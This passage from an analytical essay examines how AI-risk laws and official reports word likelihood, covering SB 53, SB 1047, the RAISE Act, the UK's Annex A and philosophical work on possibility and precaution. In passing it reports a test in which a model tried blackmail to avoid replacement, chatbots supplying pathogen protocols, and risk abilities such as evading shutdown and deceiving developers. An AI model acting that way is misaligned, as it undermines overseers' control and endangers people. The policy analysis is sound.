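California courts may not interpret SB 53 using cases about phone booths, surgery and shareholders. If they did, "foreseeable" would exclude dangers that no sensible person could have anticipated, and "material" would exclude trivial ones. The definition therefore seems to require more than a bare possibility, but nobody can tell from it how much more. Suppose one incident has a 0.1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage and another has the same chance of doing $1 trillion, so that the expected losses are $1 million and $1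 billion. Under the approach in *Basic*, a court could find the second risk material and the first not, even though they are equally likely, so no single probability threshold could define "material".

### Each company draws its own line

SB 53 lets developers decide when a model is dangerous enough to need special precautions. Under section 22757.12, each large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The law doesn't set these thresholds or require companies to express them as probabilities.

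Companies were already setting such thresholds, mostly based on what a model can do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, includes two examples. A model would reach Google's hacking threshold if it could cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact cyberattack to a tenth or less. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning mark below that level. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats, which would cross its "high risk" threshold.

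The committee's staff pointed out that capability thresholds have an advantage over probabilities because outside experts can test a model against them. But the thresholds don't measure how many people would attempt an attack. A tenfold cut in the cost of an attack matters much more if many people would attack at the lower cost than if almost nobody would. A company could estimate how many would, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

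A threshold has legal force once a company publishes it, because the company must comply with its own framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The duty to comply gives companies a reason to make vague or modest commitments, which are easier to keep, though the public can at least read a weak framework.

### The duties and the penalties

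The framework is the centre of the law. Large frontier developers must review it every year, and it must also cover their precautions, their use of outside assessors, their security against theft of unreleased models and the risks of using their models internally. The other main duties are:

- **Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as its intended uses. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part.
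- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
- **Internal-use summaries.** Large frontier developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These stay confidential.
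- **Whistleblower protection.** Frontier developers may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report, with reasonable cause, a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large ones must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that honestly and reasonably estimated that the risk was near zero would not violate this rule.

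All but one of the critical safety incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve harm that has already happened. These are deaths or injuries that result from a stolen model or from losing control of one, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". To apply that clause, a company must judge whether the risk has increased, though the law does not require it to say how high the risk was before.

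A large frontier developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company in this group, each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although some of the duties apply to them.

SB 53 does not forbid companies to train or release dangerous models. Its main duties depend on the computing power used to train a model and on the company's revenue, so even a developer whose models were perfectly safe would have to publish a framework. This is probably why the law can work without an agreed probability of catastrophe. If it banned models above some level of risk, a court would have to decide how much risk was too much, as it would have under the state's previous attempt at a frontier AI law.

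### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had also written the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed that August. Its finding that future AI "may also have the potential to be used" to create new threats, including weapons of mass destruction, was as tentative as the finding about danger in SB 53.

SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations, a developer would have had to adopt a written safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not have released the model if there was "an unreasonable risk" of the model causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill also provided for yearly independent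 audits and a state Board of Frontier Models. If a model caused harm, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

"Unreasonable risk" comes from negligence law, in which courts weigh the likelihood and size of a harm against the cost of preventing it. SB 1047 had no figure for likelihood either, but a company that judged it wrongly could have broken the law just by releasing its model.

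Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to basic uses of a large system as well as to high-risk ones. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

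These two positions are compatible if there can be evidence that something could cause a catastrophe before it causes one. A "trajectory analysis" presumably means measuring how models' abilities have grown and projecting the trend, which researchers can do before anybody is hurt. Newsom asked for this kind of evidence but didn't say what result would have justified SB 1047, or how probable a disaster would have to be.

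### What the working group thought evidence was

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published the final version, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. The Assembly committee's staff quoted it at length in the July analysis of *SB 53* and in a second one for a hearing on 11 September.

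The group drew on historical case studies and modelling as well as experiments. One case was the energy industry, whose internal simulations had predicted several future harms. The group called these harms "speculative yet potentially irreversible" and argued that outside scrutiny of the findings could have helped governments limit the long-term damage. Another was the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. In both cases, the companies causing a future harm held the best evidence about it. The group thought that AI developers likewise know the most about their own models' risks, so it wanted them to disclose what they know.

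The group wrote that some catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks and loss of control, have "unclear but growing evidence". It recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. If the yearly chance of some attack were 1% without the model and 1.2% with it, the marginal risk would be 0.2 percentage points. SB 53's exclusion for information available elsewhere follows the same idea without requiring anyone to calculate the difference.

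The group thought there was enough evidence to justify measures that would produce more, such as published safety practices and incident reports. It also favoured independent evaluation, because developers alone can't fully understand a technology this new. It didn't endorse any particular bill. Its argument supports requiring disclosure much better than it supports prohibition, since disclosure imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small.

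### From "growing evidence" to "concern"

The version of SB 53 that the committee considered in July followed the working group's wording more closely than the September version did. Its finding was that there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI systems "could pose catastrophic risks" unless developers took proper care. By September the Legislature had replaced "growing evidence" with "concern", and "could pose" with "could have capabilities that pose". It also softened a nearby finding that lawmakers should balance AI's benefits against "material risks", changing that phrase to "the potential for material risks".

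The committee's staff left these changes out of their list of the main amendments, and neither analysis explains them. One possible reason is that opponents could have disputed a claim about evidence, but could hardly have disputed that people are concerned. Newsom vetoed one bill for lack of evidence and, exactly a year later, signed another whose main finding about danger doesn't claim any evidence of it. A separate finding in SB 53 does cite the working group's report and legislative testimony as reflecting advances in capabilities "that could pose potential catastrophic risk".

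The changes to developers' duties mattered more. In July the committee had added independent audits from 2030 and a requirement that developers tell the state when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds. The Legislature dropped both. It also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) whether or not it caused harm, but now they must report it only if it leads to death or injury. The state lost the warnings that might have arrived before any harm, which are the most useful for judging how likely harm is.

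### The arguments in Sacramento

The committee's staff made the case for acting on incomplete evidence by quoting the *International AI Safety Report*, the scientific report that the Bletchley countries had backed. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early on limited evidence may lead them to adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave them unprepared, or make it too late to act, if AI capabilities advance suddenly.

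The staff wrote that experts disagreed considerably about deceptive or uncontrollable AI, partly because of "a small, albeit growing, body of evidence". Much of the evidence they cited came from tests. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and supplied protocols for making them. This shows that chatbots would provide such information, but not that a novice could carry out the laboratory work. In a test by Anthropic, a model tried to blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer was having an affair and that the model was due to be replaced. This shows that a model can behave badly in a contrived situation. The two tests make it harder to call the danger imaginary, but they don't establish a probability of catastrophe.

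Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, argued that SB 53 would help "gather more evidence" about the risks as well as address them. It noted that developers were warning of the dangers and that large companies already did most of what the law would require. Anthropic, which the law covers, supported it on similar grounds and wrote that without a legal requirement, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This argument, like the British officials' point about polluters, does not depend on a catastrophe being likely.

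Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made the most direct attack on the likelihood wording. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague, without "clear and objective thresholds", and thought whistleblowers or regulators could interpret it as they liked. It feared that companies would be investigated for what a model might enable rather than what it had "demonstrably done", and it objected to the effort of preparing for hypothetical misuse. Its letter misquotes the definition as "materially likely", while the July text has "foreseeable and material risk". The mistake somewhat supports the complaint that readers would have to supply their own standard.

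The association proposed basing coverage on a model's capabilities, how companies deploy it and what people use it for. That would only partly answer the objection about vagueness, since someone would still have to decide which capabilities were dangerous enough to cover. The association's objection to acting on hypothetical harm is more fundamental, and it conflicts with the governor's statement that the state can't wait for a catastrophe. Anyone who takes that objection literally would have to oppose every rule against a harm that hasn't happened yet.

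The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that computing and revenue are poor indicators of danger, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a smaller developer with a powerful model. The working group had similarly cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size. Legislators kept the revenue threshold to spare smaller firms, but conceded in a finding that those firms' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

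The same groups called the whistleblower standard, "specific and substantial danger", inherently subjective, because researchers working on something new may disagree about what counts as a risk. They also thought a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The complaint about the penalty is weaker than the one about subjectivity, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount must depend on severity. Two careful employees could reach different conclusions from the same test results, and SB 53 has no common scale for comparing those conclusions.

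### New York and Illinois

New York nearly took a different approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares California's law with the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version, like SB 1047, would have banned the deployment of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. "Probable" is closer to a numerical threshold than SB 53's "foreseeable", though it doesn't set one.

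Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, replaces the original text and drops both the ban and the word "probable". Its finding on danger uses California's phrase "there is concern that" but omits the examples. Its definition of catastrophic risk also matches California's, with the phrase "foreseeable and material risk" and the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. New York is stricter on enforcement, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident and setting penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

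Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two, including the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". Most of the act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reviews all three laws and defends their emphasis on disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

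Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors to assess their compliance, a requirement California had dropped. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), this is a first for a state AI law. An auditor can find that a company has broken the promises in its own framework. It is harder to judge whether the company set its danger threshold in the right place, because the shared definition includes no probability to check it against.

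## What "cannot be ruled out" means

New York and Illinois copied California's phrase "foreseeable and material risk", but the UK government's Office for Science had used a weaker one, writing in Annex A that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. The office lacked the evidence to dismiss the threat, and its statement would have been true whether the chance of disaster was one in two or one in a billion.

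Many harms that no government regulates also cannot be ruled out. For example, nobody has enough evidence to rule out that a hostile alien civilisation will pick up our television broadcasts and come looking for us, but no regulator asks broadcasters to plan for it.

Most listeners take the phrase to mean more than it literally does. A doctor could truthfully tell nearly every patient that she can't rule out cancer, so a patient who hears it assumes she had some reason to say it. Officials who raise an existential threat just before a summit invite the same inference, and readers have to guess how strong the officials' reason was.

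### Four grades of claim

Officials and their critics often run together four claims that need different evidence.

| Grade | What the speaker claims | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | Nothing known excludes the harm. | Has anyone shown that it can't happen? |
| Plausibility | Something like present conditions could bring the harm about. | Can someone describe the steps and offer some evidence for them? |
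| Non-negligible probability | The harm is probable enough, given its size, to matter. | Would the best choice change if the probability were exactly zero? |
| Likelihood | The harm will probably happen. | Would a well-informed person accept an even bet that it will happen by a stated date? |

A harm doesn't have to pass the tests in this order. Doctors could count lung cancers among smokers, and so estimate a probability, well before anyone could explain how smoke causes tumours.

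Philosophers of climate science have closely studied the difference between bare possibility and plausibility. Climate scientists often can't assign reliable probabilities to their models' results, so they call the results possible, and philosophers have asked what that commits them to. *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (Katzav, 2023) describes two common answers. On the "ignorance view", calling something possible means only that nothing known excludes it. On the "strong possibility view", there must also be some evidence for it, though supporters of this view accept very weak evidence.

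An awkward consequence of the ignorance view is that the less people know, the more things are possible. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, imagines a child who suspects that the six-year-old next door has hacked his offline Minecraft world and plays in it at night while the computer is off. Nothing the child knows about hacking excludes this. A planner who took every possibility of this kind seriously would have far too many to consider, and most would have nothing to do with the real world.

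Katzav's own test is stricter. A claim is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits with roughly correct knowledge of the circumstances and mechanisms involved. In practice, someone has to show how something like the present situation could lead to the outcome. In his example, the Antarctic ice sheet, floating ice shelves may break up as the climate warms and expose tall cliffs of ice, which might collapse and expose more cliffs behind them. In 2016 two researchers simulated this process to support the idea that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. They gave other scientists a specific process to examine, though they didn't establish that it would happen or how probable it was. The plausibility test in the table is a looser version of Katzav's.

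The philosopher Gregor Betz has also argued for finer labels than "possible", starting with Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), he calls a possibility "verified" once someone has shown it is consistent with existing knowledge, and "falsified" once someone has shown it is not. Ideas that nobody has settled either way fall in between. In these terms, the British officials claimed only that nobody had falsified the existential threat.

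Betz's standard for verification is hard to meet. Every climate model contains assumptions that scientists know to be false, so he doesn't think a model run can verify a possibility by itself. Katzav objects that this would stall most advice on the future climate, since nobody can check a prediction against everything known. Katzav's standard is easier to use for AI, because theories of how advanced AI will behave are much less developed than theories of the climate, and Betz's standard would leave almost every AI scenario unverified.

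Katzav also points out that possibilities, unlike probabilities, don't increase with agreement. If ten climate models each show that a result is possible, it is still only possible. By the same reasoning, 28 countries' signatures at Bletchley Park didn't show that a catastrophe was any more probable than one signature would have.

### Where the official phrases belong

"Could" is the weakest of the official words. California's legislators wrote that AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", but they reported this only as a concern, so they claimed at most that such capabilities are possible.

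"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is also a claim of bare possibility when it stands alone. But in Annex A the office described three routes to disaster and listed abilities that would make disaster more likely, including acting autonomously, evading shutdown, cooperating with other AI systems, improving itself, and behaving differently in training than in use. This is much of a case for plausibility, but the office didn't quite complete it. It wrote that others had "proposed" the routes, and that many experts saw "few plausible routes". Since "few" doesn't mean none, even some of these sceptics may have thought one or two routes plausible.

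The evidence for individual steps has grown since then, and now includes Anthropic's blackmail test, which California's committee staff cited in 2025. The test can't show that the whole sequence would happen, but plausibility requires only some support, and loss of control now seems to have it.

The governments at Bletchley Park wrote of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the capabilities of frontier models. The phrase locates the danger in what the models can do, which makes it a claim of plausibility. One could object that diplomats use "potential for" as a politer "could", and that the signatories named fields of concern, such as biotechnology, without describing how a catastrophe would come about. Plausibility is therefore the most that the wording supports.

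According to the main British paper, many experts saw loss of control as "a real possibility", which can be read in three ways. In everyday English, it means that the probability is not negligible and should be taken into account. Katzav uses "real possibility" for something that the world's actual mechanisms could produce, which is closer to plausibility. A British intelligence analyst might think of "realistic possibility", an official term for a chance of 40% to 50%. The everyday meaning fits best, because the officials were summarising the views of academics, who had no reason to use an intelligence scale.

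SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk" combines two grades of claim. "Foreseeable", as courts use it in negligence cases, roughly means plausible. "Material", if courts follow *Basic v. Levinson*, means much the same as having a non-negligible probability. SB 53's definition therefore requires a stronger claim than the finding legislators used to justify the law. This makes some sense, because a concern may be reason enough to make companies look for a danger, and the definition describes what they are looking for.

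None of these texts claims that a catastrophe is likely. New York's legislature came closest when it required a harm to be a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities, but it later dropped that requirement. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, however, thought an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage was more likely than not by the end of 2050. Even with rapid AI progress, the panel put the chance of more than a tenth of humanity dying by 2100 at only 10%. People call both sizes of harm "catastrophic", so a claim that catastrophe "could" happen may understate the risk of the smaller harm while fairly describing the risk of the larger one.

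### A postage stamp and an asteroid

Suppose someone claims that a new postage stamp will end civilisation. Nobody has studied the question, so there is insufficient evidence to rule the claim out. It passes the test for bare possibility but fails the other three, because nobody can describe how the stamp would do it.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why such a claim shouldn't affect a decision, using the example of a dropped pencil. Because there is "no plausible mechanism" by which dropping it could destroy the world, disaster is just as likely to follow from *not* dropping it, and the expected losses cancel. A mechanism with some evidence behind it breaks this symmetry because it gives a reason to think one choice is more dangerous than the other. Similarly, European courts do not accept a purely hypothetical risk as grounds for precaution.

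Without such a line, officials would be vulnerable to what philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". A mugger with no weapon threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the value of the victim's wallet. By the same logic, anyone could justify banning anything by imagining a big enough disaster.

The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), considers whether Pascal's mugging defeats his view that very large harms deserve attention even at low probabilities. He answers that the objection isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". The surveys mostly support him. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 would mean about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. But his reply depends on having a probability, so someone who says only that a catastrophe can't be ruled out has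 no answer to the objection.

A large asteroid is the opposite case to the stamp. Scientists understand how an impact would kill people, and one probably killed off the dinosaurs, but Ord and colleagues cite an estimated probability of about one in a billion a year. If the impact killed all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be eight deaths a year. That is enough to justify paying for some telescopes but nowhere near enough to justify moving cities underground, so whether a probability is negligible depends on the decision.

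### The black hole that physicists did rule out

Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Uncertain Risks* (2022) notes that no credible source considers this likely, but that scientific uncertainty has made it "frustratingly difficult to exclude". British officials wrote something similar about AI, but the physicists had much better evidence.

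They also had several independent arguments. Established theory implies that a microscopic black hole would decay almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably carry an electric charge. CERN, which runs the collider, explains in *Safety of the LHC* why a charged black hole would be harmless. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and any charged black holes they made would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which still exist. If stable, uncharged black holes could grow quickly, those made by cosmic rays in very dense stars would have consumed the stars long before they reached the ages that astronomers observe.

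Any one of the three arguments is enough if the other two fail. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion.

Ord and colleagues warned that such calculations can still mislead, because a calculated risk is correct only if the reasoning behind it is sound. They write X for the disaster and A for the argument's being sound:

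P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument holds, and the second is the risk if it fails. Suppose a safety report gives a risk of one in a billion, but such reports contain a serious error one time in 1,000, and a disaster would follow in one in 1,000 of those cases. The second term is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report.

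An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is plausible. The three authors cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe an older American collider, at Brookhaven, which opened after physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to put one danger at less than two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have had a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere.

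The physicists' safety argument was flawed because they had counted the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence of safety, though nobody would be around to collect evidence on a planet that hadn't survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. When they corrected for it, the upper limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion a year, so a safety argument can be flawed without the machine being dangerous.

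*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The chance that such a figure is wrong is so much greater than the figure itself that a judge can learn very little from it.

Ord and colleagues applied illustrative numbers to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety report had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, the chance of disaster given an unsound report would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown that it was. This seems too strict, because even if the report were unsound, disaster would be possible only if a black hole could form, remain stable and grow quickly.

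On the four-grade scale, the black hole remains a bare possibility. People can describe the steps, but the evidence is against them, so it fails the test for plausibility. Nobody can rule out anything in the strict sense, because any argument may contain a mistake, but physicists did rule out the black hole in the ordinary sense, and CERN uses those words.

Cosmic rays have caused collisions like the collider's for billions of years without ill effects, but advanced AI has no comparable natural track record. In the ordinary sense, then, "insufficient evidence to rule out" is true of frontier AI and false of the collider. The British phrase is therefore informative, but it doesn't indicate how probable the threat is.

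The equation also applies to people who think an AI catastrophe is impossible. Suppose someone is 90% sure of an argument that current methods can never produce a dangerous system, and would put the risk at 1% if the argument failed. That person should put the overall risk at no less than 0.1%. Both inputs are guesses, but it would take great confidence in the argument to bring the result near the risk from an asteroid.

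### The probability yardstick

Some words in the 2023 papers have official numerical meanings, set out in the probability yardstick at the end of both annexes. A UK government news story traces the yardstick to Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
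| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The bands are approximate and have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks an event has a 7% chance must round up or down.

The office wrote in Annex A that many experts saw an existential threat from AI as "highly unlikely", which on the yardstick would mean a chance of 10% to 20%. That is Geoffrey Hinton's range for AI wiping out humanity, and two to four times the median answer in the surveys of AI researchers. The sceptics surely meant something much lower.

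There are good reasons not to read the sentence that way. The office was reporting other people's opinions, and nothing suggests that those people chose their words from the yardstick. In the body of the annex, it described the same opinion as "very low likelihood", which isn't a yardstick term. It also gave no date for the threat. But the office used yardstick terms for its own judgements, such as that frontier models were "almost certain" to become more capable over the next few years. It never explained which statements the scale covered, so a reader could understandably make the mistake of applying it to all of them.

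"Remote chance" would have been more accurate, but it covers too wide a range of probabilities. It includes the median researcher's 5%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the asteroid's one in a billion. For 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. The yardstick suits everyday intelligence questions, such as whether a country will test a missile this year, where the difference between 1% and 0.001% rarely matters.

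Other writers use the same words for different numbers. Ord and colleagues describe large asteroid impacts, with a probability of one in a billion a year, as "highly unlikely". The yardstick's lowest figure for that phrase is 10%, which is 100 million times higher.

### How readers turn words into numbers

Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues had judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds Kent had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

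The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues have since tested this in experiments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, has a scale like the yardstick, on which "very likely" means above 90% and "very unlikely" means below 10%. In a 2009 study, 223 volunteers read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and gave the probabilities they thought the writers intended. Some saw only the sentences, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed beside each phrase.

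Readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the scientists intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. They did so even when they could consult the table, and their answers varied with their opinions on climate change. Printing the range in the sentence brought their estimates closer to the official ones. In 2014 the team reported the same pattern in samples from 24 countries, tested in 17 languages.

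People also assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more severe event, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011. Even "can" causes misunderstanding, because speakers use it for the most extreme outcomes in a range while listeners think those outcomes fairly probable, as Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found in *Can > Will* (2013).

These findings suggest that many readers of Annex A would have put the chance of an existential threat higher than the sceptical experts did. The phrase was near the bottom of the scale, the event was as severe as possible, and the definitions were in a table at the back. But none of the experiments used the AI documents, and the volunteers, unlike ministers, couldn't ask an adviser what a sentence meant.

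### The case for vague wording

Officials could still reasonably argue that giving a figure would have implied knowledge nobody had. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defends the yardstick's use of words on these grounds, saying that a figure such as 55% would look too precise because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data.

Katzav makes a similar argument about climate models. Scientists often can't tell what a model's past successes and failures imply about its predictions, so a probability taken from the model may be wrong by an amount that nobody can estimate. The philosopher Corey Dethier disagrees in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, arguing that the models' flaws don't justify giving up probabilities in general, and at worst call for case-by-case judgement. Katzav's argument is stronger for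 AI catastrophe, because climate models can be compared with past temperatures, whereas nobody has a model of AI catastrophe with a record to check.

Price answers this kind of caution by arguing that decision-makers often have nothing better than rough figures. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he argues that when doing nothing is itself an option, decision-makers have to work with experts' imprecise and contested probabilities.

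The argument against false precision also doesn't justify leaving out every indication of likelihood. The same UK government guidance warns analysts against sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making it clear. "Could" and "cannot be ruled out" have the same fault. Analysts can also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on their sources, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An official following this guidance could have written "remote chance, low confidence". That would have given ministers more information, though it would have hidden that some experts would choose a much higher band. The guidance covers intelligence assessments and came out in 2025, so Annex A did not breach it.

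In January 2024, analysts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put a probability on part of a question. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, they said they would use the probability yardstick for every assessment, judgement or prediction. They wrote that AI "has the potential to" generate malware that current security filters would miss, but only if it was trained on high-quality examples. They then judged it a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had enough malware for this training. They called the AI capability plausible without giving it a probability, and gave one only for whether states had the malware, which they knew something about. They also stated their assumption that there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI during the two years the assessment covered.

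The office could have broken down Annex A's three routes to disaster in the same way. It might not have been able to grade the chance of an existential catastrophe, but it could have asked its experts how likely it was that a government or company would give an AI model control of a critical system by 2030.

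## Precaution and worst-case rules

Officials who can't agree on the probability of a catastrophe can use decision rules that don't need one. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. Under maximin, officials choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Either rule can require action just because a catastrophe is possible, and some versions would require much stricter action than any government has taken on AI.

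The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums up the precautionary idea as "better safe than sorry". Part of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, which scientists proved to cause lung disease too late to prevent much of the damage. People rarely object to the slogan, but they disagree a great deal about how to turn it into a rule.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

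In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson argued that every version of the principle has the same three parts. The harm condition specifies what kind of damage counts, such as "serious" or "irreversible". The knowledge condition specifies how much evidence of that damage is enough. The remedy specifies what people should do once an activity meets both conditions. Changing any part can completely change what the principle requires. Banning anything that might conceivably cause a catastrophe would stop most of modern industry, but almost nobody would object to studying activities that have probably caused serious harm.

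The version of the precautionary principle that lawyers quote most is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". Governments may still refuse to act because a measure costs too much or because there is too little evidence to call something a threat.

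The University of Copenhagen's *Precautionary principle* treats the Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement as the two most influential versions of the principle. Scientists, lawyers and environmentalists issued the Wingspread Statement at a meeting in Wisconsin in 1998. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and has no cost test. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

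The official texts on AI fit into the same columns, though not always comfortably.

| Text | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 15 (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Full scientific certainty isn't necessary | Cost-effective measures, without delay |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Harm to health or the environment | Proof of cause and effect may be incomplete | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
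| Annex A (2023) | An existential threat | "Insufficient evidence to rule out" the threat | None |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | A "potential" for the harm | Shared research, and action "as appropriate" |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Concern" that models could have dangerous capabilities | Disclosure and incident reports |

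Unlike the Rio Declaration, the Bletchley Declaration has no clause rejecting uncertainty as a reason for delay. The governments at Bletchley Park described a large harm, admitted that they understood it poorly and promised to work together. A signatory could join the research and wait for settled science before regulating without breaking any commitment it had made there. The Declaration also has no equivalent of Rio's "cost-effective", although its signatories agreed to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

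A few days earlier, Rishi Sunak had come close to using the excuse that the Rio Declaration excludes. He argued against rushing to legislate because nobody yet fully understood AI. He could have defended himself by arguing that no cost-effective law was available, since a law is unlikely to be cost-effective when nobody knows how to write it.

Most of the disagreement about AI concerns the knowledge condition, because few people deny that extinction would be serious. In its work on precaution, the European Environment Agency has discussed using different strengths of evidence for different purposes. Courts do this when they require more proof to imprison someone than to award damages. By analogy, evidence too weak to justify banning a model might be enough to justify testing it.

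### The worst case and when to choose by it

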